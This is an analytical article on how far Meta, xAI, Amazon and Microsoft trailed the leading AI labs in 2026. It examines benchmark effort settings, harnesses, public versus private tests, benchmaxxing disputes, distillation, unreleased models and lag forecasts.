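A comparison between companies is misleading if it mixes effort settings. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on version 5 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, which is one point below Muse Ember, Meta's cheap model, and nine below Muse Wonder at maximum effort. The setting affects scores more on version 5 than it did on version 4.3. Between low and maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on version 4.3 and gains 29 on version 5, while GPT-6.1 Sol's gain rose from 10 points to 20.

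The Progress Index chart in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* compares every model at its highest setting, which is a reasonable way to measure what a company can build. Customers may care more about what they get for a given price, but Muse Wonder trails on that measure too. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored 44 at $6.95 a task, while Astra scored 13 points more at $6.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points more at $1.27. Considering price helps Meta only at the cheap end, where Muse Ember matches a low-effort Opus 5.5 at about a seventh of the cost.

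The ECI gives each model one score, regardless of its effort setting. In the August table, GPT-5.2 has 153.75 points at low, medium, high and extra-high effort. The score therefore doesn't show which setting each company's model used on the tests. OpenAI's models appear in the table at many settings and Muse Spark at only one, so the leading labs may have had more chances to get a good result. The published table doesn't show how many points, if any, this added.

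Scores on agentic tests also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and controls what it sees at each step. A good harness can pick the important error out of thousands of lines of output, or undo a bad change without restarting the job. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared coding agents in July, GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's own tool and Grok 4.5 in xAI's, but Muse Spark 1.1 ran in Opencode, which Meta didn't make. Muse Spark trailed Sol by 11 points in that comparison, but by only about six on the same firm's separate coding index, as The Decoder reported. Opencode may account for some of the difference between those gaps, though the two indices also contain different tests.

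Developers' own tables also fail to isolate the model. Meta reported a score of 57.5 for Muse Wonder Full on SWE-Marathon, ahead of its rivals. According to Leiphone, Meta acknowledges in its documentation that Astra used OpenAI's harness and Claude Fable 5.1 used Anthropic's, so the harness varied along with the model. This is a fair way to compare products, but it provides only weak evidence about the underlying models.

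Even a single model's score on a single test can depend on who reports it. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Meta's launch results gave Opus 5.5 a score of 74, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Amazon's table for Ergo listed Opus 5.5 at 71.3, perhaps because of a different version or harness. Ergo's score of 74.2 is about three points higher than Amazon's figure for Opus 5.5 but almost level with Meta's.

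### Which tasks should count?

How far Amazon's Ergo lags also depends heavily on the kind of work. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests the automation of office software, Ergo scored 70%. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google began to release on 30 September, scored 78%, so Ergo was at least two months behind. On AA-Briefcase, which uses long office projects, Fable 5.1 was already ahead of Ergo's level at the start of September, so the lag was at least three months. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Ergo's 21.3% is about a quarter of the way from GPT-5.5's score in April to Astra's in September. If OpenAI progressed steadily, it passed that level in late May, just over six months before Ergo came out.

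Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, is even more uneven. It had the best result of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when version 5 appeared, but trailed Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a test of very hard expert questions. Any single score averages out these differences, whether it comes from a weighted average or from the more elaborate model of Ho and colleagues, so two companies with the same score may be good at entirely different things.

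When Meta returned in April with Muse Spark, how the model compared with its rivals depended on the test. It was five points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 42.5% against about 76% for its main rivals, according to daily.dev's *Meta's Muse Spark is here and it's closed source*. But it came first on HealthBench Hard.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, took the puzzle score as a bad sign. Telecomlive's *Meta AI head Alexandr Wang to everyone calling Muse Spark AI model* quotes him calling the model "overoptimized for public benchmark numbers at the detriment of everything else". Wang replied that Meta had been open about the weak result, which is a fair answer to an accusation of concealment but doesn't address Chollet's criticism that Meta had trained for the wrong thing.

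### Training to the tests

Companies can raise their models' benchmark scores without improving the models as much at other work. In the crudest case, questions and answers from a public test end up in the training data. More often, developers train models on tasks that resemble the tests. Training by trial and error works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, and benchmark designers prefer such tasks because they are easy to check. A model may therefore become better at tests than at ordinary work even if nobody intends it.

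Open-weight models appear to lag closed ones by about twice as long on private tests, which keep the questions or the answers secret, as on public tests. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 put the best open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It measured the time between a closed model passing a score threshold and an open model reaching it, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, giving a lag of 4.3 months.

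Training to the tests is the obvious explanation, but not the only one. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. The public and private tests also cover different subjects. All three reasoning tests were private, for instance, so a model that is weak at reasoning would score lower on the private tests even if it hadn't been trained to the public ones.

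Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gives another reason for caution. The open-weight deficit grew from 3 to 12 points, and the firm found the widest gaps on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Open models therefore lost at least as much ground on hard science questions as on private ones. The larger deficit also seems to fit the greater use of private questions or answers, which now account for 60% of the index, up from 40% in September and 20% before that.

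### The Muse Wonder dispute

In October 2026 a developer community called BridgeMind asked Meta's Muse Wonder to program a 3D lava lamp with a transparent glass shell, moving lava and lighting, but the model produced a red cylinder. BridgeMind accused Meta of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for benchmarks at the expense of unfamiliar tasks. According to Leiphone, Wang answered that Meta had not explicitly trained the model on 3D demonstrations and in hindsight perhaps should have. He asked developers to try the model's coding.

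BridgeMind tested the ordinary Muse Wonder, while some of Meta's most impressive scores came from Muse Wonder Full. Meta's model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, also listed 3D work as a known weakness. But one of the demonstrations on Meta's launch page was a playable 3D kitchen game built by Muse Wonder, so users had some reason to think it could make a lamp.

BridgeMind's single example of a failure doesn't show how often Muse Wonder would fail, since even a model that succeeds at 80% of such requests fails at about one in five. The Arena's rankings are better evidence that the weakness is real. In November, no Meta model was in the top ten for web development, although Muse Wonder ranked fourth for text.

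The lava lamp is a good example of what checkable training tasks leave out. The program may run without errors while the glass is opaque and the lava doesn't move, and compiling it won't reveal either fault. The model has to take a picture of its own work, see what is wrong and work out which lines of code to change.

Meta had already discussed benchmaxxing on its launch page, where it presented Muse Wonder Full's results on unfamiliar tasks as evidence of versatility. Leiphone sensibly objected that "unfamiliar" can mean many things. Fixing a bug in a program the model has never seen is still a familiar kind of task, while building a lamp also requires a sense of space and materials. Meta published an average for its unfamiliar tasks, which can rise even if the model still can't do the least familiar ones.

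The charge of benchmaxxing against Meta remains unproven. Muse Wonder Full's drop from 56 points to 50 or less on version 5 gives it some support, since Opus 5.5 kept its 58 points and Astra gained four. But Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by nine, so Meta's was not the only model with a large drop.

### Do private tests hurt all four companies equally?

Meta's record on private tests is mixed. The company still ranked third among the labs when version 4.2 doubled the private share of the index in September. Muse Spark 1.3 came fourth on AA-Briefcase, and Muse Wonder was level with Astra on AutomationBench-AA; both tests are private.

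Muse Ember looks more like a model that benefits from public tests. It equals Claude Haiku 5.5 on the index and beats it on two public tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDP.pdf. On private tests, it trails Haiku on FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase and recalls far fewer facts. But Muse Ember, like Muse Wonder, also has an excellent result on AutomationBench-AA, which is private, so whether a test is public or private can't alone explain the pattern.

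xAI's figures point the other way. In its own launch table, Grok 4.7 was only 21 Elo points behind Fable 5.1 on the private AA-Briefcase but 20 percentage points behind on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0. If xAI had been training to public tests, one would expect the reverse. Ergo resembles Grok in this respect. It beat Astra on both of the private office tests in Amazon's table and lost badly to it on public science tasks. Microsoft has no recent text model with scores on either kind of test.

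For these companies, the subject of a test seems to matter more than whether it is private. Meta, xAI and Amazon all do comparatively well at office work. It would be wrong to double their lags just because private tests double the lag of open-weight models, particularly since testers can reach Grok and Muse through the companies' own services rather than an outside host.

Private tests may put the four at a small disadvantage in a different way, because AA-Briefcase relies on AI judges that all come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If a judge prefers answers from its own family of models, each leading lab benefits in about a third of the comparisons and the other companies never do. Artificial Analysis uses a mixed panel to limit this favouritism. The effect would be small anyway, because the index converts 2,000 Elo points into the full range of the test, so an undeserved 100 Elo points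 would add 0.75 points to a model's index total.

### How many months of error to allow

For a Meta or xAI model with scores on both indices, a sensible margin of error is three months either side of the midpoint of the two lags. The lags differ by almost four months on average, so each is about two months from the midpoint. The ECI's own error is also about two months, and two independent errors of that size combine to about 2.8 months. This rule of thumb assumes that the midpoint is a better estimate than either index alone, which nobody has shown.

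The measurement error is too large to show whether Meta or xAI was ahead in July 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was 4.1 months behind the leading labs on one index and 6.9 on the other, an average of 5.5 months, plus or minus three. xAI's Grok 4.5 was 4.7 months behind, with the same margin of error. Muse Wonder Full's lag of at most 33 days is also well within the error, so it can't establish that Meta had nearly caught up in October. But Meta's lag in early April was almost 19 months, and no plausible error could turn that into a short one.

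The margin of error on Ergo's six-month lag should be wider, perhaps four months, because the estimate has one main source and Amazon ran ten of the twelve tests that could confirm it. Microsoft has no recent lag estimate, so any margin for it would be a guess.

Changes in a company's lag on one index are easier to trust than the lag itself, because errors that affect every model in the index partly cancel out. xAI's lag fell by about a quarter on both indices between April and August 2026, although the two indices give different estimates of its length.

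## What does a lag between released models leave out?

Even an error-free score would only show how far apart the companies' products are. A lab may have a stronger model in-house than the one it sells, perhaps because it is still testing the new one or can't yet run it cheaply enough. The distance between the companies themselves depends on how long each one waits:

distance between companies = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

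A lag between released models leaves out how long each company waited to release its model once it was working. If the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, a three-month lag between their releases means the follower is six months behind in ability. If both wait equally long, the lag between releases matches the lag in ability. Companies rarely disclose these waits, so outsiders have to infer them from indirect evidence.

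### Announcement dates

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so it waited at least 3.8 months. Grok 4, which has the same score as o3 in Epoch AI's August table, came out 2.8 months after o3's release and 6.6 months after its announcement.

For customers, 2.8 months is the right figure, because they couldn't use o3 before April. The 6.6-month figure is closer to the gap between the two companies, but it is probably too long, because xAI must also have had Grok 4 for a while before releasing it. A month of testing would cut the gap to 5.6 months. If OpenAI improved o3 between December and April, the version it announced was weaker than Grok 4, and the gap was smaller still.

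Counting o3 from its announcement also changes other models' lags. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it was 3.7 points behind o1, the best model on sale, but 8.0 points behind o3. At the usual rate of progress, those gaps equal about three months and about seven months.

Developers did not get access to Grok 3 until seven weeks after its launch, so using the launch date makes xAI's lag look shorter. Epoch AI's table also has two dates for o1, 5 and 17 December 2024. The lag between the two models is 2.4 months using the earlier date for both, and 3.7 months using the later date for both. Mixing the dates can make it as short as 2.0 months or as long as 4.1, so a fair comparison has to use the same event for both companies.

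For the 2026 flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, Epoch AI lists the same day for announcement and release. The labs may still be waiting as long to release their models as OpenAI did with o3, but the delay can no longer be seen from announcement dates.

### Unreleased and restricted models

In August 2026, Axios reported that the leading labs had "even more capable models waiting in the wings", including some deemed too sensitive for the public. Leaving such models out makes followers look closer than they are, but the article gives no names or scores, so we can't say by how many months. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, is also unreleased, according to Epoch AI, which gives it no score.

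Followers have unreleased models too, and leaving those out makes them look further behind. On 7 December 2026, xAI still had several versions of Grok 4.8 in beta testing, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But Grok 4.8 probably doesn't put xAI ahead, since Musk told a user on 10 November that it could not beat Claude Opus 5.5.

Some models are available only to a few customers. Meta offered the "max" version of Muse Spark 1.3 only to its partners, and it scored one point more than the public version on the Artificial Analysis index. The extra point came largely from longer reasoning. Artificial Analysis found that the max version reasoned 62% more on GDPval-AA and 28% more on the simulated bank job, where it scored 52% and the public version scored 47%.

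That one point put Meta above GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 but left its lag at 2.8 months. Restricted access made more difference in October, when Meta was about a month behind with Muse Wonder Full, which only subscribers could use, and one to four months behind with the ordinary Muse Wonder.

xAI might have held the ECI lead in July 2025 if Grok 4 Heavy had been scored. The model was on sale, but Epoch AI's table lists it as "Unreleased", without a score. The leader at the time, o3-pro, was less than a point ahead of the ordinary Grok 4. OpenAI's heavier versions have scored between 0.5 and 2.7 points more than its standard models, averaging 1.3. With that average gain, Grok 4 Heavy would have scored about 148.4, just above o3-pro's 148.04, and would have led until GPT-5 came out four weeks later. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error, so xAI's lead is only a possibility.

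### Do followers depend on the leaders?

A lag shows when a follower reached a level but not how it got there. The first lab to try a new approach has to find out whether it works. Later labs know that it does, and they can study the leader's publications and sometimes train on its models' answers. A follower that is four months behind might therefore have needed much longer than four months to catch up on its own. If so, its lag understates how far behind it is, and it would slow down if the leaders stopped releasing models.

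The spread of reasoning models shows how much a successful example can help other labs. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic all had reasoning models. But the example wasn't enough for Amazon and Meta to follow as quickly. Amazon released Nova 2 in December 2025, and Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, almost 19 months after OpenAI's models.

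Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a more direct way to learn from a leader. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that distillation lets developers improve their models rapidly. It also reported Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

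#### xAI

The best evidence about the four American followers is about xAI. During his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). TechRound, citing The New York Times, reports that he said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology and that AI companies generally distill one another. Musk had no reason to invent this, since it embarrassed him in his own case. But "partly" could mean a small share of the training data or a large one.

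Musk also said it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". That could be a much weaker form of dependence, because a developer can check a model's answers against a rival's without training on them.

xAI also reportedly relied on Claude for programming, where Grok was weak. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* summarises a report by The Information that this training went on for months. xAI's developers also used Claude through Cursor for their own work, until Anthropic cut them off in January 2026. xAI's co-founder Tony Wu then told his team to expect "a hit on productivity" and said the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*.

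If xAI had depended heavily on Claude, one would expect it to fall behind after the cut-off. Its lag on the ECI did grow, from 3.0 months for Grok 4.20 in February to 8.3 months for Grok 4.3 Beta in April. By July, however, Grok 4.5 had matched GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents.

We can't tell from this how much the loss of Claude slowed xAI down, because its engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary service called Blackbox AI. According to the same report, xAI's team for the first phase of training had also shrunk to fewer than five people, and an employee accidentally deleted important training data, which set work back two to three weeks. Cursor's later help with Grok 4.5 may explain much of the recovery.

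#### Meta and Microsoft

The evidence suggests that Meta used weaker teachers. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* described a model codenamed Avocado, which Meta planned to release in the spring, possibly without downloadable weights. Muse Spark fits that description. Meta was training Avocado with the help of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*.

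Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma are all families of models with downloadable weights, and none was at the frontier. In Epoch AI's table at the time, the strongest downloadable Qwen model scored 145.0, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.6 and Gemma 3 scored 131.1. Muse Spark scored 154.6, almost ten points more than the best of them, which is about eight months of progress at the usual rate. Meta may have saved time by using these models to write or check training data, but it can't simply have copied their abilities. The scores don't rule out that Meta also used stronger models.

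Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), published on 2 June, states, "We don't distill from other labs". It also reports that people preferred the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. MAI-Thinking-1 has no ECI score. If it was as capable as Sonnet 4.6, Microsoft was 6.4 months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had reached that level in November 2025.

Meta's and xAI's July models were both 6.9 months behind on the ECI. On these figures, avoiding distillation did not leave Microsoft further behind than xAI. But Microsoft's 6.4-month figure could easily be too low, because Microsoft ran the comparisons itself and people's preferences on the Arena can differ a lot from benchmark results.

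#### Does catching up prove independence?

One counterargument is that Meta and xAI both closed large gaps within months in 2026, which would be hard if they were much weaker than their models made them appear. Other trailing labs moved just as quickly. Artificial Analysis counted two labs with a model above 50 points in early June and six by 17 July.

However, we would also expect labs to catch up quickly if learning from the leaders is easy. The recoveries show that a long lag can end suddenly, but not that Meta or xAI could have led. Results that no leader had yet achieved are better evidence of independence, because there was nothing to copy. Grok 4's score on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2025 was nearly double the previous record. According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.7 scored almost three times as high as Claude Fable 5.1 on a test of legal work. Both tests are narrow and the second result is the company's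 own, but the results make it unlikely that xAI got all of its models' abilities from rivals.

### Have past lags predicted later ones?

The table below uses ECI data from September 2026 to compare two ways of predicting how far behind a company's next model will be on release. One assumes the lag will be the same as when the company released its previous model. The other uses the company's lag on the day before the new release, when its best model is at its oldest. All figures are in months.

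| New model | Previous model's release-day lag | Lag the day before release | Actual release-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Muse Spark | 6.7 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

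The lag on the day before is a poor guide. It was off by 4.2 months on average and was too long in eight of the nine cases. Meta's lag of 18.8 months in early April 2026 was off by more than a year.

The previous release-day lag is a better predictor, with an average error of 2.2 months. The error averages 1.2 months for seven of the nine models, but is more than five months for each of the other two, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.3 Beta. Those were the two times a company suddenly fell further behind, which is what a forecaster would most want to know in advance.

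Guessing 5.3 months every time would have been slightly more accurate than either method, with an average error of 1.9 months. This comparison is a little unfair because 5.3 is the average of the actual lags, which nobody knew beforehand. Still, it suggests that a company's last lag is little help in predicting its next one, beyond what we know about followers in general.

#### A forecast for 2026

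FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried a broader approach. Early in the year, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five labs on five factors, of which the quality of their existing models was only one:

| | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Automation of research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
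| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

FutureSearch picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second. Google had the best average, but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and to the labs' use of AI in their own research. It called Grok 4 and 4.1 "underwhelming" and Llama 4 "a bust", but described Meta as a dark horse and said xAI had a chance.

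In early September, the part about the followers looked wrong because Meta and xAI ranked third and fourth among labs on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Google.

By late October the forecast looked right again, because the leading labs held the top six places on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index. In mid-November the top three labs were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in the order FutureSearch had ranked them for talent and for automating research. With only three labs, that match could easily be luck.

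The ranking by computing power did much worse, since it put Anthropic last and xAI second. FutureSearch had written that xAI could overtake Google in training large models if its Colossus data centre succeeded. But other companies can also use the computers xAI builds. According to 凤凰网, SpaceX's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission show that Colossus II trains Grok 5 and also provides computing power to Anthropic, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

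#### What happened to the September lags

Meta fell in the ranking because the leaders released several new models within a few weeks and the new version of the index suited Meta's models less well. Its lag did not clearly grow, since September's 2.8 months is within the range for the ordinary Muse Wonder.

xAI's lag did grow, because it released no new flagship after Grok 4.7 on 21 September. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where that model was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's lag had reached about five months by 7 December, counting from Sol's release in July.

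Musk attributed the delay to Grok 4.8 partly to a rewrite of xAI's software, which no benchmark could have revealed. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that xAI had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used AI software packages, with its own systems in C and C++. The rewrite took six to eight months, according to 凤凰网, and Musk expects later models to benefit. If he is right, some of xAI's present lag comes from work that will speed up its later progress, much as Meta's year without a release was partly spent rebuilding.

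Musk's forecasts have been less reliable than the simple methods in the table. In November 2025 he said Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and would be the smartest AI in the world by every measure. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April, Musk said xAI was training seven models at Colossus II, including one with six trillion parameters and one with ten trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. Grok 5 was still unreleased on 7 December.

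On 10 November 2026, Musk predicted that Grok 5 would beat Claude Opus 5.5 and might be ready in two or three months. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 between 9 September and 12 October. If Grok 5 arrives on that schedule and only just passes Opus 5.5, xAI will be three to five months behind on the day of the release.
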